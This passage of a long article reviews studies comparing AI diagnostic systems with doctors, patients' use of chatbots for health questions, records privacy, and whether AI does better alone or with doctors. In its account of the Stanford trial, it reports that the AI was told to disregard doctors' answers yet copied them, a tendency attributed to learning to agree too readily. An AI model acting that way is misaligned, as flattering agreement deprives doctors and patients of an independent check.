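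Most of the authors are affiliated with the company that makes Doctorina, which is a reason for caution about its first place. They had no obvious motive to favor the general-purpose models, though they would benefit if doctors looked weak. The reviewers rated those four models in a separate round from the doctors and Doctorina, so small differences between the two groups, such as Gemini's lead of under two points over the doctors on treatment, mean little.

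The study also shows why diagnostic accuracy is not a reliable measure of treatment quality. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the right disease but got a rating below "good" for its tests or treatment. In 14 others, it named the wrong disease but got good or excellent ratings for both. Several causes of a sore throat call for the same care, while two patients with the same cancer may need different drugs.

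These results are more favorable to AI than those of older studies. Nkansah and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI did about as well as doctors overall but worse than expert doctors. They also cite research in which general-purpose models did worse than doctors on cases from real patient data, and worse still when they had to gather information step by step. The models in the 2026 comparisons are much stronger, but 76% of the studies in the meta-analysis had a high risk of bias, and using newer models doesn't correct flaws in study design.

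### A study with patients in a clinic

AMIE, a conversational system from Google, has been tested with real patients. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, March 2026) reports the results of a study at a Beth Israel primary care clinic. One hundred patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat before an urgent care appointment, while a person monitored the conversation for safety.

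AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one eventually recorded in the patient's chart 90% of the time and had it in the top three 75% of the time, according to the medical education site ReachMD. Graders who did not know the source rated AMIE and the primary care doctors about equally on diagnostic quality and the safety of their plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

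The comparison between AMIE and the doctors was uneven. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports surveys of doctors after 60 of the visits. In 16 of these, the doctors said they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. In most of the others, they had presumably seen AMIE's work, which may have influenced their own diagnosis and the one in the chart. But the doctors could examine the patient, while AMIE had only a typed conversation, so doing about as well as they did is a good result for AMIE.

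*Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, from Google Research, describes a later version of AMIE that uses sound and video. Google is also running a nationwide randomized study of conversational AI with Included Health, a virtual care company. A randomized study can show whether patients who use the system fare differently from those who don't.

### What written cases leave out

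A doctor working from a written case does not examine anyone, perform a procedure, or see the patient again if the first treatment fails. Brodeur and colleagues mention that doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient seems, and that the study's cases did not cover surgical decisions. Joseph Alderman, an anesthetist at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that making diagnoses and treatment plans from written information is "only a small part of the job most doctors do."

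BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) observes that medical licensing exams have the same limits. The exams test reasoning separately from the rest of practice, which is still useful because reasoning matters. But a doctor who passes them must then train for years under supervision, so an AI's success on written cases is at most a reason to begin testing it on patients.

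Some of these objections do not apply to the Harvard emergency experiment. It used the hospital's records as staff had left them, messy and incomplete, so they had not been edited to point toward the diagnosis. The patients were a random sample of those admitted, not a selection of rare cases. The graders also used follow-up visits to decide what had been wrong with each patient.

The study does not answer the objection about examination, because o1 could use only the findings that staff had written down. It also does not show any effect on patients' health. If o1 identifies a disease at triage an hour before the emergency doctor would have, the earlier diagnosis matters a great deal for a heart attack but hardly at all for many other conditions.

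An AI can also recognize an illness but misjudge how urgent it is. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, tended to err toward caution. These results are for specific products and do not show how doctors would have done on the same cases.

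### Where AI does better, equally well or is untested

| Task | Result for AI alone against doctors alone | System |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing from written or simulated cases | Better in most tests | o1-preview, MAI-DxO, Doctorina, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 |
| Diagnosing early from sparse emergency records | Better than two internists | o1 |
| Choosing tests and initial treatment on paper | Better, but only on a few written cases and in simulations | o1-preview, Doctorina, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 |
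| Diagnosing emergency patients on admission | No significant difference | o1 |
| Listing dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss | No significant difference | o1-preview |
| Diagnosing clinic patients and planning safe care | About equal, though doctors had often been able to see the AI's work | AMIE |
| Making plans practical and economical | Worse | AMIE |
| Examining patients, performing procedures, adjusting treatment over months, improving patients' health | Untested in these comparisons | None |

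The results marked "no significant difference" come from small samples and older models, so they do not prove that AI and doctors are equally good at those tasks. A current model might do better than o1-preview at listing dangerous diagnoses, but someone would have to test it.

The doctors in these comparisons were mostly generalists and internists, but for a patient with a difficult heart condition, the relevant second opinion is a cardiologist's. Google has evaluated AMIE in cardiology, oncology and ophthalmology, but only in simulations. Kennedy's comparison with "any doctor in the country" includes the best specialist for each patient's disease, and these studies do not test AI against that specialist.

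## Second opinions that patients get from AI

*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* defines a second opinion as independent guidance that a patient seeks from another physician in the same specialty, often intending to return to the first. The review lists more accurate diagnosis among the benefits, and delayed treatment and confusion among the drawbacks. An AI system doesn't meet the definition because it isn't a physician, but it might still help patients find out whether the first opinion was right, which is why they seek a second.

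Research cited in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* found that second opinions from doctors lead to a new diagnosis in 2% to 60% of patients and a change of treatment in 20% to 60%. In general internal medicine, only about 10% of patients get a new diagnosis. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* cites a review of second-opinion services for cancer patients in which the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis changed in 12% to 69% of cases. People mostly ask for a second opinion when the first doctor found no explanation or the treatment isn't working, so these figures don't show how often doctors are wrong about patients in general. A change also isn't always an improvement, because the second doctor may be wrong.

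### What makes a second opinion useful

A second opinion is most useful when its source makes different mistakes from the first doctor, has the relevant facts, and can find out who is right if the two disagree.

| | Second physician | AI that a patient consults |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Has different training and habits, but has often read the first doctor's notes | Has no ties to the first doctor, but learned from much of the same literature and depends on the patient's description |
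| Access to the facts | Can examine and question the patient and look at the original scans | Can go through a very long record, but has only what the patient uploads or types |
| Settling a disagreement | Can order a test or call the first doctor | Can suggest a test, which a clinician usually has to order |

A patient who uploads a whole medical record to an AI for a second opinion gives it the facts, but also the first doctor's diagnosis and reasoning, which can make the opinion less independent. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, show that this kind of framing can affect an AI's answers. They gave ChatGPT Health written cases, some of which included a remark by family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the remark raised the share of answers with a changed urgency rating from 3.3%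 to 13.3%. A doctor's note that the problem is minor might well have a similar effect, although the researchers did not test that. Physicians giving a second opinion face the same risk when they read the first doctor's notes.

The best argument for AI second opinions is that AI can take in more of the facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Morgan Gleason, a 27-year-old who had spent more than a decade with a debilitating autoimmune disorder. She uploaded 16 years of medical records to ChatGPT, which named a different disease from the one her doctors had diagnosed, and the new assessment got her into a clinical trial. Few doctors would have had time to read all of those records. But this is one success, and newspapers are less likely to report on patients whose chatbot was wrong. Gleason's mother, Amy Gleason, is now one of the officials in charge of bringing AI into the healthcare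 system.

An AI can raise a question that it lacks the facts to answer. In *Consumer AI Is Healthcare's New Front Door. Who's Deciding What Happens There?* (Mulè, 2026), a physician and executive at the clinic company Carbon Health describes a patient who arrives with a cough, fever and body aches after a chatbot has suggested pneumonia. Telling pneumonia from an ordinary viral illness takes an exam and perhaps an X-ray.

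### The plan to put medical records on phones

Kennedy wants Americans to have their full medical records on their phones, with AI to synthesize them. This goal depends mainly on the Health Tech Ecosystem, a program launched in 2025 by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which Mehmet Oz runs. *Digital Health Tools and Technologies* (Ochieng, Cubanski and Neuman, 2026) explains that the program works through voluntary pledges. App developers, insurers, record vendors and health information networks agree to use common standards so that an app can collect a patient's records from the different places that hold them.

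CMS (2026) reports that more than 700 organizations had pledged support by April 2026. It presented tools from more than 50 companies that month and also opened the Medicare App Library, a website where people with Medicare can find apps that have passed a review. Of the first apps, only the conversational AI assistants, which can do things like check symptoms, come close to offering a second opinion. The others help with diabetes and obesity or replace paper forms with digital check-in.

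In June, Ochieng and colleagues counted five apps available in the Medicare App Library and eight more on the way. In its *Requirements for the Medicare App Library*, CMS asks developers to verify users' identities, disclose their data sources and complete a security checklist. These checks protect patients' records, but an app could pass all of them and still give bad medical advice.

CMS celebrated the program's first anniversary in July with a coffin labeled "RIP CLIPBOARD." Health IT Answers' *One Year Anniversary of CMS Health Tech Ecosystem Initiative* reports meaningful progress on some pledges, especially the adoption of standards, while others lagged. In November, Burchell (2026) argued in *From pledges to progress* that voluntary commitments from individual developers would not be enough even to get rid of the clipboard. Burchell works for Altera, which sells record software and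 is part of the industry that made the pledges.

Technology companies have also had unusual access to federal health officials. *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) describes a chat room run by CMS where officials and executives planned the campaign to get Americans to manage their health records with apps. Officials used it to invite companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Microsoft to a February meeting about chatbots for patients. At least 35 industry organizations attended the meeting, which the Food and Drug Administration held but did not list on its public calendar.

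By late 2026, patients could already do much of what Kennedy described without waiting for the program, though this often meant downloading records from several hospitals and uploading them one at a time. Ochieng and colleagues report that three-quarters of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and older told KFF, a health policy research organization, that they had used an app or website to see their records or lab results. In July, OpenAI rolled out Health in ChatGPT, which lets users upload medical records and connect data from Apple Health, according to KFF Health News' *Understand The Risks Before Sharing Your Medical Records With ChatGPT, Experts Warn* (2026).

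### Which privacy law applies after an upload

The main federal medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. It gives patients a right to copies of their records, but it generally stops protecting a copy once the patient sends it to an app of their choosing, unless the developer handles the data for a provider or insurer. A lab report that a patient uploads to a chatbot can therefore lose HIPAA protection even though the hospital's copy keeps it.

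The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, because federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. A patient's protection under federal law therefore depends heavily on the company's privacy policy, which few people read before uploading a file. The commission's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users if someone obtains or shares their data without permission. Some states go further. Washington generally requires a company to get consent before it collects or shares health data beyond what the requested service needs.

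Developers can also sign up to the CARIN Code, a voluntary code of conduct for apps that handle health data. *What CMS's Medicare App Library Means for Patient Access, Transparency, and Trust* (Wickenhauser, 2026) presents accreditation under the code as a way to make consumer apps accountable. Wickenhauser works for DirectTrust, which provides accreditation.

### How many Americans ask AI about their health

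In a 2026 KFF poll, 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of chatbots' advice to patients. That is roughly 85 million people. Mulè reports a lower figure of one in four adults, or more than 66 million, from a West Health and Gallup survey released in April. The figures probably differ because the polls asked different questions.

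Many of these people want a first opinion. In the KFF poll, 41% of users said a major reason they used AI was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had researched a question with AI before seeing a doctor, and 56% had done so afterward. Only those who used it afterward could have been checking what a doctor told them, and some of them may just have wanted a term explained.

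Experiments with members of the public have mostly tested first opinions rather than second opinions. Participants had symptoms, real or imagined, but no doctor's diagnosis to check.

### What happens when members of the public use the chatbot

The most informative experiment is a randomized study led by researchers at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

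The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

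| Who or what gave the answer | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The models, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The models, at some point while chatting with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| The participants, after chatting with a model | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a chatbot. Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. The models working alone were right about the level of care in 56.3% of cases, far below their diagnostic score.

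The scoring may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favored longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring cannot explain why they did worse than people using a search engine, whose answers were scored the same way.

The models are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released several generations of better models. A newer model might lose less accuracy when an ordinary person uses it, but higher scores on medical exams would not show that. Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on exam-style questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with participants' results.

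Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario did not predict the real participants' scores. This is a reason for caution about tests such as the Polish consultations, in which AI systems beat doctors at questioning simulated patients.

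A much larger study had more favorable results. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited users of Google's Fitbit app to discuss their own symptoms with an AI system built on Gemini. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people took part. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the system. In one, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. In the other four, the AI interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

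The interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that asked the standard questions medical students learn and versions that chose their own. For 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the AI's five most likely diagnoses included the reported one significantly more often than the five from doctors who read the same conversation.

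The doctors in this comparison could not ask questions, and the diagnoses used to check the answers came from what participants remembered or chose to report. Unlike the Oxford team, Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list rather than what users concluded from it or did next. Their results suggest that a better interview can recover much of the information that patients leave out, but they don't show whether patients then make better decisions.

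### Tests of advice about urgency

The consumer tests of 2026 have concentrated on triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health soon after OpenAI launched it in January. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance problems, which gave 960 answers. The assistant underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. It also overrated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that needed only home care, though it never recommended an emergency department for any of them.

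The emergency figure comes from 64 answers to only four cases, all involving either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood of someone short of insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the assistant never underrated the emergency. It seems to have recognized textbook emergencies and missed those that become dangerous as they progress. That is a serious fault, but the figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

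The format of the test also affected the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the assistant choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same cases on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original format, the models underrated the urgency of the four emergency cases in 17% of answers. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely.

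The higher figure is less alarming than it looks because all of those free answers recommended care the same day. They counted as errors because the answer key required the emergency department immediately. Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if certain signs were present, but the test allowed only one message, so it couldn't show what would happen after the patient checked for those signs. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the 51.6% figure doesn't carry over to other models, but they couldn't test whether it was right for ChatGPT Health because they did not have access to it.

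More recent models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, covers questions that patients might ask about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Even the lowest of these rates, 8%, is high when a patient who can't breathe could be told to wait too long. However, the researchers wrote the questions themselves, and there is no figure for how often worried people without a chatbot would also have waited.

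### Why a model can do well and its user badly

A doctor chooses the relevant facts for a written medical case, but a patient has to work out what to mention. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations in their study and found that the first message gave only part of the relevant information in 16 of them. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The participants had the full scenario in front of them, and someone in pain would presumably do worse.

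Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the interview matched the one eventually accepted. Chatbots can ask questions too, but they often give advice first.

Hua and colleagues sent ChatGPT a short message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The reply began with common symptoms of food poisoning and advice about fluids and bland food, and ended with a question about other medical conditions. If the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis. But a patient who stopped reading before the question might not mention the missed dose.

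The researchers then tried four such cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgency first, none of the 12 replies did this. The problem therefore came partly from how the models were set up, which developers can change. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting case. Because the researchers used only four invented cases, their test shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

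Patients have to recognize the right answer when it appears in the conversation. In the Oxford study, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants were not much good at picking out the right ones, as only 38.7% of their final answers were correct. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

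People without medical training may also struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The group was very small and young, but the finding is consistent with the Oxford results.

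A patient seeking a true second opinion has some advantages over these participants. A doctor has already asked the questions and recorded the findings in medical terms, so uploading the record should give the AI more complete information at the start. The patient also has only one diagnosis to check. Judging the AI's answer is still difficult, and it is hardest when the AI and the doctor disagree.

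### How much a disagreement should count

In a hypothetical example, doctors make 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong. An AI reviews them all and disputes 60 of the wrong ones. It also disputes 90 of the 900 right ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of its 150 objections, 60, or 40%, are correct. The AI catches most of the doctors' errors, but its objections are more likely to be wrong than right because it reviews nine times as many right diagnoses as wrong ones.

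If the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the doctors, perhaps because it learned from the same literature or relied on their notes, it might dispute only 20 of the wrong diagnoses while still disputing 90 right ones. Then 20 of its 110 objections, or 18%, would be correct.

The share of the AI's objections that are correct also depends on which patients ask. If treatment isn't working, the diagnosis is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, and the AI still disputes 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Then 180 of its 250 objections, or 72%, are correct.

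| Invented case | Correct objections | Errors among the diagnoses the AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong diagnoses, AI catches 60 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 40 of 850 (4.7%) |
| 100 wrong diagnoses, AI catches 20 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 80 of 890 (9.0%) |
| 300 wrong diagnoses, AI catches 180 | 180 of 250 (72%) | 120 of 750 (16%) |

In general, the share of the AI's objections that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of diagnoses that are wrong, *s* is the share of wrong diagnoses that the AI disputes, and *f* is the share of correct diagnoses that it disputes. The same formula applies to a second physician. Nobody has measured *s* and *f* for patients who take a doctor's diagnosis to a chatbot, so the real percentages could be much better or worse than these.

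The right-hand column shows the chance that the doctor is wrong when the AI agrees. In the first case, agreement lowers that chance from 10% to 4.7%, so the patient can be more confident. If the AI and the doctor share blind spots, agreement lowers it only to 9%, so the patient has almost no reason to be more confident, even if the agreement feels reassuring.

Even when an AI is right to question a diagnosis, the alternative it suggests may be wrong. For example, it may correctly say that a patient doesn't have arthritis but wrongly suggest that they have lupus.

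### What a patient should do when AI and the doctor disagree

If the disease is serious, an objection with a 40% or even an 18% chance of being correct is worth raising with the doctor. But it is not enough reason to stop a drug or cancel an operation without talking to anyone.

The fact behind the AI's objection is the most useful thing for a patient to bring to the doctor. In the earlier example of the man with a forgotten penicillin allergy, the AI could point to a letter on page 640, which the doctor can check in a minute. If the AI can't point to anything specific, the patient can ask it which finding or test would tell the two diagnoses apart, then ask the doctor whether anyone has looked for it. A doctor who has already ruled out the alternative should be able to explain how. If the doctor can't, or if a decision that is hard to reverse, such as major surgery, depends on the answer,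 the patient has a good reason to see a second physician in the relevant specialty.

Patients can also make the AI's opinion more independent by starting with their symptoms, test results and medications, leaving out the doctor's diagnosis, and telling the AI to ask questions before it answers. If it then reaches the same diagnosis, the agreement is stronger evidence that the diagnosis is correct. This is harder when patients share a full medical record, because the diagnosis may appear throughout it.

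Disagreements about urgency need a different rule, because an unnecessary trip to the hospital does much less harm than an untreated heart attack. If the AI recommends emergency care and the doctor can't be reached quickly, the patient should go. The patient should also go if the doctor has told them to and the AI advises waiting.

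## Whether AI works better alone or with a doctor

The AMA and the American College of Physicians want hybrid care, in which a physician decides with AI's help or checks what AI decides. Combining the two makes sense if AI reasons well about a case but lacks facts that a doctor can collect. But Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two coauthors argued in their *JAMA* essay that for many tasks, hybrid care will soon be worse than AI-alone care, in which AI makes the clinical decision and no clinician reviews it first.

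### The argument of the JAMA essay

Emanuel wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) with Neal Khosla, Vinod Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. It appeared about six weeks before Kennedy spoke. Medical Economics dates it August 14 in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), while epocrates dates it August 17 in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians. 凤凰网 wrongly reported on September 5 that it had come out that month.

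The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing diagnostic tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than humans and AI together.
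3. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skills.
4. AI-alone care is therefore likely to become the best care for these tasks.

Owens reported that the authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030." Emanuel (2026) repeated the forecast in September in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. The forecast covers only cognitive work, since current robots can't perform surgery or deliver a baby on their own. It also excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

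Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from written or simulated cases. One exception is a 2023 randomized trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The authors dismiss the meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, though epocrates points out that developers have also since replaced the models the authors rely on.

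Two of the essay's authors stand to profit if health systems take their advice. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his son Neal is Curai's chief executive. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports that Neal Khosla wrote that the company's mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at "the core cognitive work of medicine." *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad responds that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. His defense of the essay is also a criticism of the journal, and the essay's premises still have to be judged on the evidence for them.

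### What happens when people and AI work together

The second premise carries most of the weight. Without it, the first would only be a reason to give doctors better AI.

Its main support is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans with AI improved results on tasks where humans were better than AI, but did worse than AI alone on tasks where AI was better. Medical Economics also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone or the better of the two working alone.

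A doctor using AI can do worse than AI alone and still do better than a doctor alone. Suppose a doctor scores 70, an AI 90, and the two together 85. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors AI should compare the 85 with the 70. The comparison with the 90 matters only if care by AI alone is a real alternative.

The paper also compares medicine with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years afterward a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. By 2017, computers alone had surpassed the best such teams. But a chess program has complete information about the board, so a human partner can contribute only judgment, whereas a doctor may also know something about the patient that the AI does not.

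The most direct test of doctors and AI together is a randomized trial led by Stanford researchers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, March 2026) tested 70 doctors, nearly all internists, on up to six written cases in an hour. The cases came from real patients and had not been published. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

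The AI was GPT-4, instructed to analyze each case independently, compare its answer with the doctor's and criticize both. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to one of two workflows. When AI gave the first opinion, doctors entered the case into the AI at the start and could use its answer as they wrote their own. When AI gave the second opinion, doctors first answered using references such as Google and the medical database PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response and decided whether to revise.

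| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as a first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the answers that doctors in the second-opinion group gave before they consulted the AI. Both groups with AI did significantly better than this. AI alone had the highest average, but it was not significantly better than either assisted group. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for AI alone, which is close to the median.)

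The order of the scores is what Emanuel and his coauthors would predict, but the gap between AI alone and the assisted doctors is small. It could be due to chance, though the trial was too small to rule out that involving a doctor lowers the score by a few points. The score for AI alone is based on only 30 answers, five for each case.

Their essay cites an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues that was much less favorable to doctors. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, so the two trials can usefully be compared. Doctors scored 16 points below the AI when they used ordinary GPT-4, and two to five points below it when they used a version set up for collaboration.

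Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, and that is the most likely explanation because GPT-4 alone did no better than before. However, fewer of the doctors were new to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Goh, Gallo and colleagues had suggested that their participants lacked skill in writing prompts, so some may never have seen the answer that the AI gave when it received the whole case. If so, a low score for doctors using AI is weak evidence that they reject good advice.

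### Why it mattered who answered first

The two workflows did not differ significantly in overall score. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the answer that would affect a patient.

The likely reason is that the AI copied the doctors. In the second-opinion workflow, the researchers gave the AI the doctor's answers along with the case but told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree too readily.

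Doctors can anchor too, shifting their own answers toward the first one they see. In this trial, that would have helped them, because the AI's answers were usually better than theirs. With a weaker AI, or on cases where the AI lacked an important fact, seeing its opinion first could make doctors' answers worse.

A hospital could avoid both problems by having the doctor and the AI answer separately before either sees the other's opinion. Everett and colleagues tried to do this with instructions, but that wasn't enough. Software that withholds the doctor's answer from the AI would be more reliable.

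### How doctors make AI's answers worse or better

A doctor can override correct advice from an AI. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, this tendency appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

A doctor can also accept wrong advice. In the Stanford trial's second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four. Yet 97% of the doctors in that group said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter, the medical technology expert who had commented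 on Kennedy's remarks, recounts a conversation about this risk with Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford. Mello said a doctor might learn to trust an AI that is right 20 times in a row, and then accept its advice when it is wrong.

Doctors can correct errors that the AI misses. One participant in the Stanford trial noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The AI revised its reading of the case after the participant pointed this out. In the earlier example of the man with a new heart murmur, the doctor could correct the AI because only the doctor had listened to his heart.

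Written cases give doctors little chance to do this. An anonymous reader commenting under Prasad's post explains that an expert has already checked the facts in such cases, so a doctor who reviews the AI's answer can correct only its reasoning, which is where the AI is strongest. In real care, somebody has to check whether the facts are true. The reader cites a 2025 experiment in which models repeated or elaborated on a planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their outputs. Current models may do better, but no model can tell from the text alone that a plausible finding in the chart is out of date.

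People can also improve an AI's answer by giving it their input first. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a study in which AI improved the diagnoses of residents, who are doctors in training. The models also made better diagnoses when they received the pooled diagnoses of several residents. This is evidence that the second premise does not always hold, although the study involved few cases and no senior doctors.

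### When a human check helps and when it harms

Suppose a doctor reviews all of an AI's decisions and fixes 40% of its errors, but also replaces 2% of its correct decisions with wrong ones. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is.

| AI's accuracy | Errors before review | Errors the doctor fixes | Errors the doctor introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
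| 90% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 21 |

The same doctor, with the same habits, prevents 22 errors in the first case and adds 16 in the second. In general, a review reduces errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* is the share of its correct decisions that the doctor wrongly overturns. With an AI that is 90% accurate, this doctor could overturn up to 4.4% of the correct decisions before the review added more errors than it removed. With one that is 99.9% accurate, the limit is 0.04%, or one correct decision in 2,500.

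Emanuel told Southwick that as AI improves, a doctor who corrects it becomes more likely to introduce an error than to fix one, and he used a figure of 99.9% accuracy to explain this. His arithmetic is right, but AI has not reached that level in the tests described here. GPT-4 scored 87% in the Stanford trial, and the best system in the Polish consultations named the right main diagnosis 82% of the time. At this level of accuracy, a careful doctor can still prevent more errors than they cause.

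The calculation assumes that the doctor's habits stay the same as the AI improves. A doctor who learns that the AI is nearly always right might override it less often, which would lower *o*, but might also check it less carefully, which would lower *c*. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although fixing one fatal drug dose could be worth causing 20 unnecessary blood tests.

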